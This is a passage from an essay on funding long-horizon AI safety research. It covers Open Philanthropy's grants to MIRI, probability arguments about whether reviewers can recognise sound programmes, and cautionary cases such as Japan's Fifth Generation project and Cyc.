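Funders may leave out neural networks simply because the argument from expected value doesn't need them.

### Whether a funder must be able to picture success

Coefficient Giving still doesn't require strong evidence that a project will work. But its current page adds that Coefficient tries to fund only people with clear goals and outputs that others can assess, and turns a project down "if we aren't sure what 'success' would look like". This condition matters more to long-horizon safety research than any of the precedents on the page.

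Neural networks would have met this condition in 1995, and Christiano's work on heuristic arguments and much of interpretability research meet it now. Agent foundations meets it if a sound theorem counts as success, but not otherwise. If Coefficient Giving means success at the final goal, its rule would have allowed the bet on neural networks but would exclude much of the research that people defend by citing neural networks as a precedent.

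One response is to give the research a nearer goal. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, runs a programme on mathematical assurance for AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency redirected the programme in response to rapid advances in frontier AI, and now aims to build a broader set of mathematical tools and demonstrate their value in cybersecurity. People can find out fairly soon whether a tool keeps attackers out, though one that does may still fail to restrain a highly capable AI system.

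### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it considered funding MIRI, then the main home of agent foundations. The proposed grant was $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI chose five recent results for review, all in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy sent four of them to its technical advisers, who included Christiano and Amodei, and to outside reviewers, mostly computer science professors. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet published and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed it. That staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make AI safer.

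The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, although they agreed that the work was technically non-trivial and one praised a paper highly. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

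MIRI had predicted this reception. It said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews were almost worthless as evidence. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic, which gave MIRI's view some support. But the same prediction would also have come true for a programme that had made no progress.

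Open Philanthropy decided against the large grant and gave MIRI $500,000. Some of its reasons had little to do with the papers, such as MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment and its record of inspiring other researchers. It also reasoned as a hits-based funder, noting that its assessment might be wrong, that few other people were working on the problem, and that traditional funders were unlikely to pay for research like this. It expected that continuing to fund MIRI in two or three years would require a stronger case that was easier to evaluate.

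Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

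Two more grants followed, one in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and one that Open Philanthropy made in 2020:

| Year | Grant | Period | How Open Philanthropy decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations about the research, but other reasons to support MIRI |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
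| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee investigated the grant |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | A committee combined its members' judgements to set the amount |

MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, together with money still due from the previous one, came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. That is nearly nine times the annual support it received in 2016. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before.

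A funder who accepts a 90% chance of failure will make many reasonable grants that achieve little, so MIRI's setbacks don't show that the grants were a mistake. But Open Philanthropy couldn't easily have learned from the outcome either way, because the value of agent foundations is still in dispute.

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint, that Open Philanthropy based its funding on bad forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argues that its decisions assumed human-level AI was about 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining the world, and he asks for any evidence against this. One commenter, who used to work at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agrees that these were roughly its views around 2020. But the commenter doubts that they affected technical grants much, because people mostly plan for early and dangerous scenarios, which they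 can influence most. Expecting human-level AI sooner might not have helped MIRI, since the advisers in 2016 thought its research would be least useful if deep learning succeeded quickly.

### Why a portfolio needs recognisable hits

A venture capitalist doesn't need to work out which investments were hits, because successful companies pay their shareholders. But a method for aligning AI does nothing until developers use it, so somebody has to tell it apart from methods that only appear to work.

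AE Studio makes a simple mathematical case for funding many neglected approaches. If each of 100 approaches has a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 approaches, the chance that at least one contains a crucial idea is over 99%. AE Studio still uses this reasoning on its website, where it recommends taking "many shots on goal". The calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, which AE Studio acknowledges is a simplification. More importantly, it doesn't account for whether anyone can tell which idea is the crucial one.

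Suppose that 10% of safety programmes are sound, meaning that their methods would really make highly capable AI systems safer. Reviewers approve 70% of the sound programmes and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 programmes, they approve 70 that are sound and 270 that aren't, so the chance that an approved programme is sound is

70 / (70 + 270) ≈ 21%

Now suppose there is a test that passes 99% of sound programmes and only 1% of unsound ones. It passes 99 sound programmes and 9 unsound ones, and the chance rises to

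99 / (99 + 9) ≈ 92%

The reviewers approve 70 of the 100 sound programmes, but they fail because they also approve so many unsound ones. If only 1% of approaches were sound, as in AE Studio's example, about 2% of the approaches they approved would be sound. Funding 1,000 approaches instead of 100 would make it almost certain that the portfolio contained a crucial idea, but the share of sound approaches in it would still be about 2%.

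Defenders of hits-based giving reply that one hit can pay for many failures. Coefficient Giving makes this point about the Green Revolution, the pill and the polio vaccine: a portfolio with just one such success and many failures would still have done a great deal of good per dollar. This is true as long as a failure costs only the money spent on it, but a false success in alignment can cost far more. Let V be the benefit when developers adopt a sound method and H the harm when they adopt an unsound one, and suppose they adopt everything that gets approved. Leaving aside the cost of the research, the average result per programme is

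0.07V − 0.27H

with the reviewers, and

0.099V − 0.009H

with the test. With the reviewers, the portfolio does more harm than good if H is more than about a quarter of V. With the test, H would have to be 11 times as large as V.

Adopting an unsound safeguard does little damage if it is cheap and developers don't relax their other precautions because of it. Developers could then adopt every safeguard that looked promising without knowing which ones worked. An unsound method does much more damage if people use it to decide whether a system is safe to deploy.

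Asking more reviewers helps if they judge independently. Each approval then multiplies the odds that a programme is sound by 70/30, so five approvals in a row would raise the probability from 10% to about 88%. But requiring all five would reject about 83% of sound programmes. Reviewers in a small field also tend to share assumptions. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's staff were often friends with the people they funded or consulted. He wanted them to disclose these ties and seek out other views, but thought that refusing every grant supported mainly by their friends would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

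An enthusiastic review is much weaker evidence for a programme if the funder has already heard from many unenthusiastic reviewers. If 12 independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of liking an unsound programme, the chance that at least one of them likes it is about 99%. In MIRI's case, the enthusiastic review deserved more weight than this calculation suggests, because most of the earlier reviewers hadn't seen logical induction.

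Being able to recognise hits also helps funders improve. A malaria-prevention funder can watch malaria rates and learn which of its judgements were good. Coefficient Giving asks its staff to forecast whether grants will succeed and tracks the forecasts, which should help in most fields. In long-horizon safety research, though, the outcomes a funder can check within a few years are mostly ones like whether a grantee published a paper. A funder could become very good at predicting those without getting better at choosing sound research.

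### Long bets that disappointed

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a strategy by its successes because its failures are no longer visible. Histories of AI focus on neural networks partly because they succeeded, and give much less attention to two other large bets from the 1980s.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years, it spent several hundred million dollars on computers that would run many logical deductions at once, which it hoped would reason and converse with people. The engineers built working machines, but these never came close to the more ambitious goals. Cheaper general-purpose computers soon caught up with the machines, and few companies wanted the technology.

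The project alarmed American computer companies, and several of them set up a joint research organisation partly in response. Douglas Lenat started Cyc there in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His team wrote down facts and rules that everybody knows, such as that people can't be in two places at once, and entered them by hand in a logical language. Lenat turned Cyc into a company in 1994 and led it until he died in 2023. By then Cyc contained millions of rules and had found some commercial and government customers, but it hadn't produced the general intelligence Lenat wanted. Large language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary text.

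The Fifth Generation project had government backing and followed the dominant approach to AI. Its failure gives contrarians some support, because a funder who followed expert enthusiasm in 1982 would have backed the wrong programme.

Cyc is a better comparison for Hinton's work, especially in its later decades, when most AI researchers expected little from it. A funder comparing Cyc with neural networks in 2005 would have seen that each had a determined leader who had worked on one idea for at least 20 years, and that each had found some practical uses without convincing the wider field. Supporters blamed Cyc's slow progress on too few rules, and that of neural networks on too little data and computing power. Only the explanation for neural networks turned out to be right.

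Both programmes persisted under scorn, so the funder couldn't have used persistence to choose between them. That test would have been like a reviewer who approves every programme. If 10% of all programmes are sound, 10% of the approved ones are too. The funder would have learned more from how each programme performed when it got more of what its researchers said it needed. Researchers could train a neural network on more examples and measure whether it made fewer errors. It was much harder to tell how much closer to common sense another 100,000 rules had brought Cyc.

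In Do's profile, Hinton advises researchers to look for something they think everyone else is doing wrong, and not to give up on it until they understand why they themselves are mistaken. This is good advice where experiments can reveal mistakes, but in a field without a decisive test, a researcher could follow it for an entire career without finding a reason to stop.

### Attempts to count the failures

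Karnofsky raises survivorship bias in a footnote to the 2016 essay. He accepts that nobody knows how many projects failed for each success, but he doesn't think the examples come from a huge pool. He argues that the philanthropists behind them would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent donors interested in their issues before they made their famous gifts.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that thousands of forgotten donors like McCormick may have each funded a different contraceptive. But Karnofsky chose the issues after people knew which gifts had succeeded. If each of 100 issues had five prominent donors, every list would be short, but there would still be 500 donors in total. Open Philanthropy made a better attempt to avoid this bias in its research on how young fields grow, which covered successes such as the conservative legal movement but also cryonics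 and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which has yet delivered what its supporters hoped for.

Karnofsky's answer may work better for AI than for philanthropy. AI was a small field for most of its history, and people probably pursued dozens of approaches for 20 years or more, not hundreds. If so, two enormous successes are a fairly good record. But that number depends on what counts as a separate approach, and nobody seems to have made a careful list.

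The success rate matters even to a funder who accepts that most programmes will fail. Suppose a hit is worth 100 times the cost of a programme. If two programmes in 40 succeed, the portfolio returns five times what it cost, but if two in 400 succeed, it returns only half. The larger portfolio would be worth funding if a hit were worth 1,000 times the cost, which may be true for alignment. But a funder could use the same assumption to justify almost any programme that claims to prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't help them choose between such programmes.

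In 2016 a member of the effective altruism community offered $1,500 to anyone who could settle the question for philanthropy. One suggestion was to take the ten largest foundations of 1975–2000, find their biggest hits, and ask whether those hits justified everything the foundations had spent. A more detailed plan was to compare funders who looked for hits with those who preferred proven methods, and to have judges rank the grants without knowing who had made them. The reward rose to $2,000, but the project stalled in 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records usually began after 2000.

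Better records would make such a count possible for vaccines or crops. For safety research, someone would first have to decide which grants were hits, and the original proposal acknowledged that the value of reducing existential risk might never be known.
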